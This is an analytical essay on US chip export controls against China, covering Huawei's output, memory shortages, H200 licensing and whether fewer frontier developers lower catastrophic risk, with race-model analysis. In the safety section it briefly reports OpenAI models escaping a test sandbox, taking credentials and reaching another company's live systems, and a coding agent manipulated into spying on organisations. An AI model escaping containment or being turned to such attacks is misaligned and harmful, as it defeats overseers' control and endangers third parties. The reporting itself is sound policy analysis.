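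The bigger change was in policy towards chip buyers. Earlier programmes subsidised Chinese chipmakers but left private companies free to buy from Nvidia, which had a near-monopoly. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* reports that the industry ministry has since added home-grown AI chips to the official procurement list for the first time. Chinese suppliers have also come under pressure to meet up to 80% of domestic demand, and Beijing has restricted purchases of American chips.

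Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that the controls "appear to have spurred" Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. The caution is warranted because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, which would have led any government with a chip policy to pay more attention to AI chips. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese buyers more than that of officials, since officials already wanted self-sufficiency, while buyers had a good alternative to domestic chips until the US removed it.

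### How much China makes

Counting chips exaggerates China's output, because Chinese chips are less powerful than American ones. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. ChoZan reports that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 of these chips, which would match the performance of about 360,000 H100s, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

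Rated speeds can also overstate a chip's performance. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend modules, with a combined theoretical speed of about 300 quadrillion operations a second. That is 0.78 quadrillion per module, nearly 80% of the H100's rated speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of the H100's performance. The system also draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent. Huawei's newer 950PR is better but still trails the H200 in calculation and memory speed.

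Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That would be at most about 174,000 B300-equivalents if Nvidia produces as much as the Institute for Progress forecast. The institute expected a similar amount, 167,000, from all Chinese companies together.

Huawei's revenue is rising, but neither of two forecasts shows it catching up with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei to fall further behind, with the gap between the two companies' AI chips possibly reaching 17 times by late 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Council*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to lag by three to four years through 2030. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every year and a half, that lag would make them only four to six times as fast as Huawei's. The two forecasts probably measure performance differently.

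### Lithography, yields and memory

To make an AI chip, a factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese manufacturers have trouble at every stage, though memory currently limits them most.

Printing is difficult because ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet scanner to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses an older type and exposes the wafer several times to draw lines finer than one exposure can produce. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Nvidia is moving to denser circuits, which Epoch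 AI expects to remain unavailable to Huawei.

Misaligned circuits lower the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Good public figures on yield are scarce. *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?*, a web page that gives no source for its numbers, puts the yield on Huawei's production line at 40% in early 2025, up from 20%, with a target of 60%. If that is right, Huawei doubled the number of working dies it gets from each wafer, and reaching the target would raise that number by another 50%.

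SMIC is also adding capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei may well have enough factory space while smaller companies are short of it. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese column, describes 15 chip companies competing for one production line, with Huawei taking 43% of the advanced capacity and Cambricon 11%. Huawei's share of 60,000 wafers would be about 26,000 a month, and SemiAnalysis' baseline forecast for Huawei requires at most 20,000.

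A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, even though China's producers of ordinary memory are having a record year. Huawei ships high-bandwidth memory of its own but has not named the manufacturer. Epoch AI's estimate of 4% includes chips that use stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Up to three-quarters of its 2026 production may therefore depend on memory it cannot count on replacing.

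The shortage already affects prices. Chinese manufacturers raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% in two months, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews. The controls are only part of the cause, since memory has become more expensive everywhere. Epoch AI expects China's memory gap to narrow by 2030 as domestic production grows, at which point how weak the processors are will matter more.

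### Controls on chips and controls on tools

The number of home-grown chips sold in a year cannot exceed either what customers want or what factories can make:

output = min(demand, factory supply)

Controls on finished chips raise demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking tools and memory reduce their supply. In 2026 Chinese companies are paying more for domestic chips and still ordering millions of Nvidia cards, so demand clearly exceeds supply. Taking Nvidia out of the market therefore cannot add many Chinese chips in the same year, and mostly lets Chinese chipmakers charge more.

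The controls' effect on China's chip industry is larger over several years. Chinese chipmakers can spend their higher profits on factories and engineers, and customers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips learn to use Huawei's. Brookings points to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relies entirely on Chinese chips. Once a company has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington later lifts the controls.

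Tool controls slow but do not stop the conversion of those profits into chips. SemiAnalysis' figures show SMIC's advanced capacity growing by almost 80% in two years, and Huawei is building its own factories, some of which are not under export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the controls can at best slow and disrupt the two companies' efforts. It also reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chip production. Ren had reasons to sound confident in front of Xi, so his statement is better evidence of what Chinese leaders were hearing than of what Huawei could do. Tool controls may also weaken over time because they give Chinese toolmakers a captive market, as chip controls do for Huawei.

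The controls have probably left China with fewer and worse chips of its own design so far, while making more of the supply chain Chinese. Without the rules that bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, Huawei could have TSMC make the chips it designs and could buy South Korean memory for them. Its chips would almost certainly be better and more plentiful, but fewer would be both designed and made in China, and SMIC would have lost its most important customer for advanced production. The protected market has sped up investment in home-grown chips and the development of software for them more than it has sped up the chips themselves.

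The chip controls gave Chinese companies more money and customers, but the controls on chipmaking tools and memory offset much of that boost. This could change around the end of the decade if Chinese companies learn to make high-bandwidth memory in volume, because the extra money and customers would then help them more.

### The H200 as a test

If American chip controls were protecting Huawei's market, selling China good American chips should have opened it. In 2026, Washington began licensing approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which is much better for training than any chip made in China. By May it had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

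Beijing then imposed its own limits. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities of chips for training, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance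 and Tencent take deliveries*.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. By processing performance, that stockpile would equal about 170,000 B300s, roughly the Institute for Progress' forecast for all Chinese chipmakers in 2026. However, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. Even at the price of the much weaker RTX PRO 5500, that would buy only about 210,000 chips, so the 600,000 figure is too high unless most of the stockpile dates from earlier quarters.

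Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 from China and linked it to China's efforts to develop its own AI hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that China was probably "many years behind".

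Chinese companies may have wanted the chips even though they ordered few. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Orders for Nvidia's graphics cards also suggest that Chinese companies wanted its chips. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that they avoided Nvidia's RTX 6000D graphics card in 2025 because it cost too much for its performance. After Nvidia discontinued the card, its price in China doubled, and companies rushed to order its successor. Chinese regulators were already discouraging some purchases from Nvidia in 2025, so price may not have been the only reason companies avoided the RTX 6000D. But by late 2026 companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get, and the main obstacle to getting H200s was their own government.

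Beijing therefore now protects Huawei and Cambricon from American competition, as Washington's chip controls already did. Even if Washington had dropped all its conditions on H200 sales, Beijing could still have kept most of the chips out. This weakens the argument that selling chips now would keep China dependent on American technology. Beijing appears willing to accept American chips for work that Chinese chips do badly, while reserving the larger and easier market for domestic suppliers.

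Beijing might not have restricted imports if the controls had never existed. In 2021 it already wanted self-sufficiency, yet it let Nvidia dominate the market. One explanation is that Beijing and Chinese companies learned from the controls not to rely on American supply. Washington had cut off the A100 and H100 in 2022, the A800 and H800 in 2023, and the H20 for about three months in 2025. A buyer offered the H200 in 2026 had good reason to expect another cutoff, and Nvidia's halt in November, whatever its cause, would have confirmed that expectation. The other explanation is that Beijing had little to protect in 2021, because Chinese AI chips were too weak to replace Nvidia's, and that it would have restricted imports as soon as they improved, even without the controls. The H200 episode fits both explanations because it shows only what happened when Washington relaxed the controls after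 several years.

The terms of the offer make Beijing's refusal even harder to interpret. Washington was offering the H200, a chip one generation old, under licences it could withdraw, while keeping the best chips for other buyers. Beijing may have refused large imports to protect its chipmakers, to avoid depending on a revocable licence, or to hold out for a better offer. Nvidia plans to start commercial deliveries of the RTX PRO 5500 in early 2027, and Beijing's response should help show which of these motives mattered. If Beijing wants to protect its chipmakers, it has more reason to block this card than it had to block the H200, because the card is useful mainly for inference, which Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips.

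## Is frontier AI safer in fewer hands?

If the controls delay China's best models by some months and leave the country with far fewer chips, they also keep powerful AI in fewer hands. Many safety researchers welcome that, according to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post answering the researcher Zilan Qian, because they think the spread of powerful AI adds to existential risk and the controls reduce that spread. The post accepts that the controls reduce the risk, but says supporters are naive to expect Chinese colleagues to agree, because the argument leaves out who gets to keep the technology.

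If frontier AI spread more slowly, fewer developers could cause an accident. Terrorists and other attackers would also get dangerous abilities later, which would give defenders time to prepare. Governments that later want to slow AI down would have fewer companies to inspect and fewer countries to persuade.

### Fewer developers, fewer accidents?

If one developer's accidents are independent of another's, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

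P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance that the first developer causes one, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five developers with a 2% chance each. The total is 9.6%, and without two of them it would be 5.9%. Now suppose one of the five is careless and has a 10% chance, which raises the total to 17%. Stopping two of the careful developers lowers it to 13.6%, while stopping the careless one lowers it to 7.8%. So it matters a great deal which developers the controls stop.

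The export controls don't seem to have stopped any of the leading Chinese developers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025. It concluded that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier and at the global frontier for open-weight models. There might have been more of these companies without the controls, but the controls have mostly just delayed Chinese developers. A delayed developer still reaches the same dangerous stage of development eventually. The delay makes an accident at that stage less likely only if something improves in the meantime, for instance if the leading developers work out how to control dangerous systems and publish the method.

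The most capable AI systems are currently in the United States, so that is the first place to look for an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Export controls on China could not have prevented this accident, which Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame on the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to seal the environment.

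The hope that an agreement would need fewer parties has also come only partly true. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Belfield argued that frontier training would soon cost so much that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He pointed out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the control list for nuclear technology has between six and 59. He expected that no start-up could raise enough money to train a frontier model, though he acknowledged that better algorithms could change this. The start-ups Moonshot and Z.AI have since come within months of the frontier.

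Any agreement would still need China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they could support a pause in frontier development, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that each would pause only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. These American developers evidently consider Chinese developers close enough rivals that a pause would have to include them.

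### How careful are American and Chinese developers?

Holding Chinese developers back is worth more if they are the careless developers in the formula. The most systematic comparison comes from the same index. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

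| Company | Country | Score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.AI | China | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

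The five American companies average 1.78, about a C−, and the three Chinese ones 0.74, about a D−. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, and none has published a safety framework. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as voluntary documents explaining how a developer will test, monitor and control its most advanced models. Most cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, but they differ in how often the developer tests and what it promises to do if a model proves dangerous. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research that found that American laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an exception; its evaluations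 resemble those in the United States and Britain.

The index probably overstates the difference in how safely the companies behave. A company can lose marks for publishing little, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's survey. Published promises can also change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. xAI, where the reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team, scored below Z.AI and Alibaba, and its owner, SpaceX, runs the world's largest AI data center. A careless developer with a lot of compute may well be American, and the controls don't restrict American developers' access to chips.

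Chinese regulation makes up for some of what the companies leave undone, but less than its reputation for strictness suggests. Much of it concerns political content. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, Zhang says the system relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI but added no new legal requirement, and that new national guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

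Even so, Chinese institutions have begun to pay more attention to catastrophic risk. In February 2025 China created its own counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, a step that Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees as part of a more concrete discussion of such risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has set up a working group on AI safety and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control. But a large state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. It also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

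So the leading American developers do more about catastrophic risk than the leading Chinese ones, and can show more of what they do. This is a reason to prefer that the American developers reach dangerous capabilities first, but a modest one, because the reviewers gave the best of them a D+ for existential safety and called the industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

### What are a few months worth to defenders?

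An attacker doesn't need chips to misuse AI. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group used a closed American model over the internet. Because the model ran on systems Anthropic controlled, the company could at least detect and disrupt the attack.

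Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it can't take the model back, and users can strip out the safeguards and run copies that no one monitors. The most capable open-weight models now come from China, so export controls affect misuse mainly by delaying those models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar without safeguards. It tested open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best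 closed models of four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the gap is shrinking even with the export controls in force.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 recent flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the network results show what the model could do to a small and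 badly protected company.

Attackers already use such models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC also says that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). More months to prepare would do little for organisations that have ignored known weaknesses for years.

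Software makers seem to be using the time better. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month and that large technology companies now repair hundreds in one update. They will need to keep fixing vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by December 1, two models had solved the hardest range AISI has built. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, anyone could download a model with comparable ability by about mid-2027, although AISI warns that past gaps may not predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps.

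If the controls delay Chinese models by three to twelve months, they may account for most of this preparation time. That is a benefit, but cyberattacks of this kind fall short of a global catastrophe. An engineered pandemic would be more likely to cause one, and vaccines and protective equipment take longer to prepare than a software update. AISI tested only cyber skills and draws no conclusion about others. Where defences take years to build, a delay of several months mostly just shortens exposure to the danger by that amount of time.

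### Do the controls encourage open release?

The controls could also make dangerous open models more likely by giving Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own hardware, and the company still gets attention that attracts investors and staff. Webster also suggests that officials in Beijing may enjoy seeing cheap Chinese models undercut American companies whose government restricts China's access to chips.

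Jin and colleagues looked for signs of such a response in data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers often "fork" a project, or copy it to their own account, so they can use or change it. The researchers counted forks in the five weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip production, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to large language models with other projects, and activity in China with activity in the United States. After the events, each language-model project received an average of 0.143 more forks a week from China than in the week before, and 0.012 more from the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects.

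The study found an association between the controls and the rise, but it doesn't show that the controls caused it. The researchers also located programmers crudely, assigning every fork made before 6 p.m. to China and every later one to the United States. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's records normally use, "China" includes the European and Indian working days and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest would therefore look mostly Chinese. Other events may also have contributed. For example, DeepSeek published its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release would have attracted programmers even without the rule.

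Forks also measure how many people copy open models, while the risk depends on whether companies decide to publish them. The evidence that export controls encourage publication is mixed. Jin and colleagues report that Z.AI and Moonshot moved from a mixture of open and closed models to a more open strategy while the controls were in force, but DeepSeek's worldwide success in early 2025 may have prompted the change instead. Chinese policy favoured open source before 2022, and Meta used to publish leading open models without a comparable shortage of chips. Still, companies that are behind have less to lose by giving models away. The controls help to keep Chinese companies behind, so the controls may encourage openness even where chips aren't the immediate problem.

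The controls probably delay dangerous open models, since most leading Chinese developers would have had some reason to publish their models even without the controls. But the controls could bring them sooner if, with plenty of chips, those developers would have kept their best models closed and sold access to them, as OpenAI does. In that case the controls would have delayed the models but then helped make them available to everyone, which could easily be worse than having them earlier but closed.

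Beijing may itself restrict access to China's frontier AI. In July 2026 officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt anything already public, so it would not end open release. But it would cover some of the most dangerous uses. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

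Webster thinks that cyber threats to China's own interests could eventually turn Beijing against open release, but notes that it let companies publish Kimi K3 and its predecessors. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, describes the October draft as a reminder that Beijing could stop the supply of open models if it chose to. If it does, criminals and terrorists will lose their best source of models, so the delay that American controls impose on Chinese models will matter less for misuse by these groups.

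### Do chips denied to China speed up American developers?

Even if export controls slow the spread of frontier AI, they may not slow its progress. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to China goes to another customer, usually an American one. The controls could therefore lead someone to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, sooner.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but the Institute for Progress' figures for 2026 allow a rough estimate. With the controls and some smuggling, American buyers add the equivalent of 4.96 million B300 chips. Had Nvidia sold China its old 26% share, they would have added 4.32 million, so the controls give them about 15% more. Alexander's rule of thumb for turning compute into months then gives

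speed-up ≈ log₁₀(4.96 ÷ 4.32) × (12 to 24 months) ≈ 0.7 to 1.4 months

If China had bought 45%, the speed-up would be 1.5 to 3 months. The same method gave a delay of 6 to 16 months for China, without accounting for rented chips. The American speed-up is smaller because the diverted chips add little to an already large stock. It could be smaller still because American companies would use some of the extra chips to serve customers, and because chipmakers might have built more factories over several years if they could sell to China.

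For people who think the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, the controls are worse if they speed up AI development by even a month. Some would even accept a weaker American position in exchange for more time. They made this case in reply to *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025), which attacked the Trump administration's chip policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, argued that a government determined to win the AI race should at least keep its advantage in compute. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found this bizarre coming from someone worried about AI safety. He asked whether it was worth telling opponents to stop "shooting themselves in the foot", and thought that trying harder to win would make international cooperation less likely.

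Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that selling American chips to China might be good for the world. American laboratories would lose resources to Chinese companies, which he considered followers with little desire to race, and which would use the resources less effectively or for something else. He would rather have three more years before human-level AI than bet on American developers being more careful. A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz, who also thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon. Orthonormal read him as showing people who did want to win the race that their goal required chip controls.

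Ruthenis' preference is coherent, but chip sales are a poor way to satisfy it. By the estimate above, they would have delayed American developers by one to three months, far short of three years, and sped up Chinese developers by more than that. The view that Chinese developers did not want to race was also easier to hold in May 2025 than it is after Kimi K3. Ruthenis conceded that the best opposing argument was that keeping chips in Western hands would make a ban on dangerous AI easier to enforce. He would still have given that up for a few more years, but a change in export policy could not provide those years by itself.

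### Power in too few hands

Keeping frontier AI in fewer hands is not always safer, because a single company or government that owned all of it could use it to take power and keep it. People who seize power today need soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse to go along. A group with enough capable AI would need far fewer of them. The group could also break into its opponents' computer systems, watch for resistance everywhere and stop anyone else from building comparable AI. If that left most people permanently without a say in their future, it would be a global catastrophe even if nobody died.

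The controls could add to this danger by weakening China, the one country that might otherwise match American AI. Washington showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act on its own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and could do nothing about it.

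Defenders of the controls reply that the United States has checks on power that China lacks, including independent courts, contested elections and a free press. At least four American companies also compete to develop frontier AI, and there is some evidence that they can resist their government. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable resistance. A Chinese government with equally good AI might restrain the United States, but a few people in a second country could then take lasting control.

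The strength of this reply depends on whether those checks would work fast enough. Courts take months or years to decide a case, and a company's refusal achieves little if another will accept the work. The *AI Safety Index* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from earlier bans on military use. Checks inside the companies are no stronger. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

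Belfield proposed to keep AI in few hands but give more governments a say over it. The United States and its allies would build frontier AI with private companies, and other countries could buy advanced chips if inspectors certified their regulation. Belfield thought such a project would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a single company or state. The proposal would also make export controls a condition that any country, including China, could meet. By contrast, the June directive excluded allies along with other foreigners.

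American companies are currently close to one another in AI capability, and Chinese models are months behind. That lead is probably too short for anyone to dominate the world, but it could keep growing if AI begins to speed up AI research enough. The side with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers, and export controls would widen the gap every month.

The open-weight models that help criminals also protect countries against this kind of dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep these models as a hedge against losing access to American AI, since no foreign government can switch off a copy running on a country's own machines. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so future versions depend on whether Beijing continues to let companies publish them.

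## What do models of technology races say about holding a rival back?

Export controls can also change how carefully developers work. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to test, while one that is falling behind may skip tests to catch up. Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory, looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Nobody designed the models below specifically to judge chip controls, but most include something that controls would change, such as the gap between the leader and the laggard. Their results differ on whether widening that gap makes a disaster less likely.

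### Spending a lead on safety

The simplest model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

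Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can take more care until these two values are equal, which happens at

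s = Δ ÷ e (or at 1, if Δ is larger than e)

If the leader took any more care than this, the laggard would find it worthwhile to overtake. The chance of a disaster is then:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

An export control lowers the laggard's capability and so increases the lead, Δ. If enmity is 1 and the control widens the lead from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of a disaster falls from 90% to 60%. But a control may also increase enmity by making the rival more hostile, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. If the lead widens from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. A control therefore reduces risk in this model only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows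 how to convert a lead measured in months into a value of Δ.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of a disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A control that stopped some developers altogether would therefore usually lower the risk, but the American controls have mostly delayed Chinese developers.

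Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. These assumptions favour holding a rival back, because the laggard can cause a disaster only by overtaking the leader, and a leader with a big enough lead can prevent that and still be careful.

### A laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, drops both assumptions. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or try to deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version, which it understands better, is safer. At the third level, the technology is completely safe,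 so a state benefits from waiting if it gets there before its rival wins.

The draft compares a tie, in which both states are at level 2, with a gap, in which one is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The laggard at level 1 has no safer version to fall back on, so if it deploys anything, it takes the full risk. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at much lower risk. Whether a gap is safer than a tie therefore depends on whether the laggard waits. That depends on e × p, where e is enmity (how bad it is to lose, on a scale where a disaster is 1) and p is the chance that one attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race. Under conditions that the draft spells out, there are three cases:

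- If e × p is at most twice the disaster risk of the safer version, both states wait until the technology is safe, and there is no risk.
- If e × p is above that level but no higher than a cutoff τ, the laggard waits, and a gap is safer than a tie.
- If e × p is above τ, the laggard gambles, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

In one of the draft's numerical examples, each attempt has a 1% risk of disaster with the safer version and an 11% risk with the most powerful one. Both states then wait if e × p is at most 0.02 and τ is between 0.02 and 0.15.

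In this race, a chip control could keep the rival at a lower level of knowledge and could also reduce p, because a state with few chips gets less out of what it knows. The risk falls if the control makes even the rival's best attempt hopeless, because the rival then gives up. But if the control only pushes a capable and very hostile rival from level with the leader to slightly behind, the rival starts to gamble and the risk rises. The leader may then take more risk as well, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

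Chinese developers still seem able to compete, since their best models are only months behind. Enmity is harder to judge. In this model, a delay of several months is dangerous if Chinese leaders think losing the AI race would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, but it makes everyone safer if they think losing would be bearable.

Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should try to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and doing so never increases the risk in their model.

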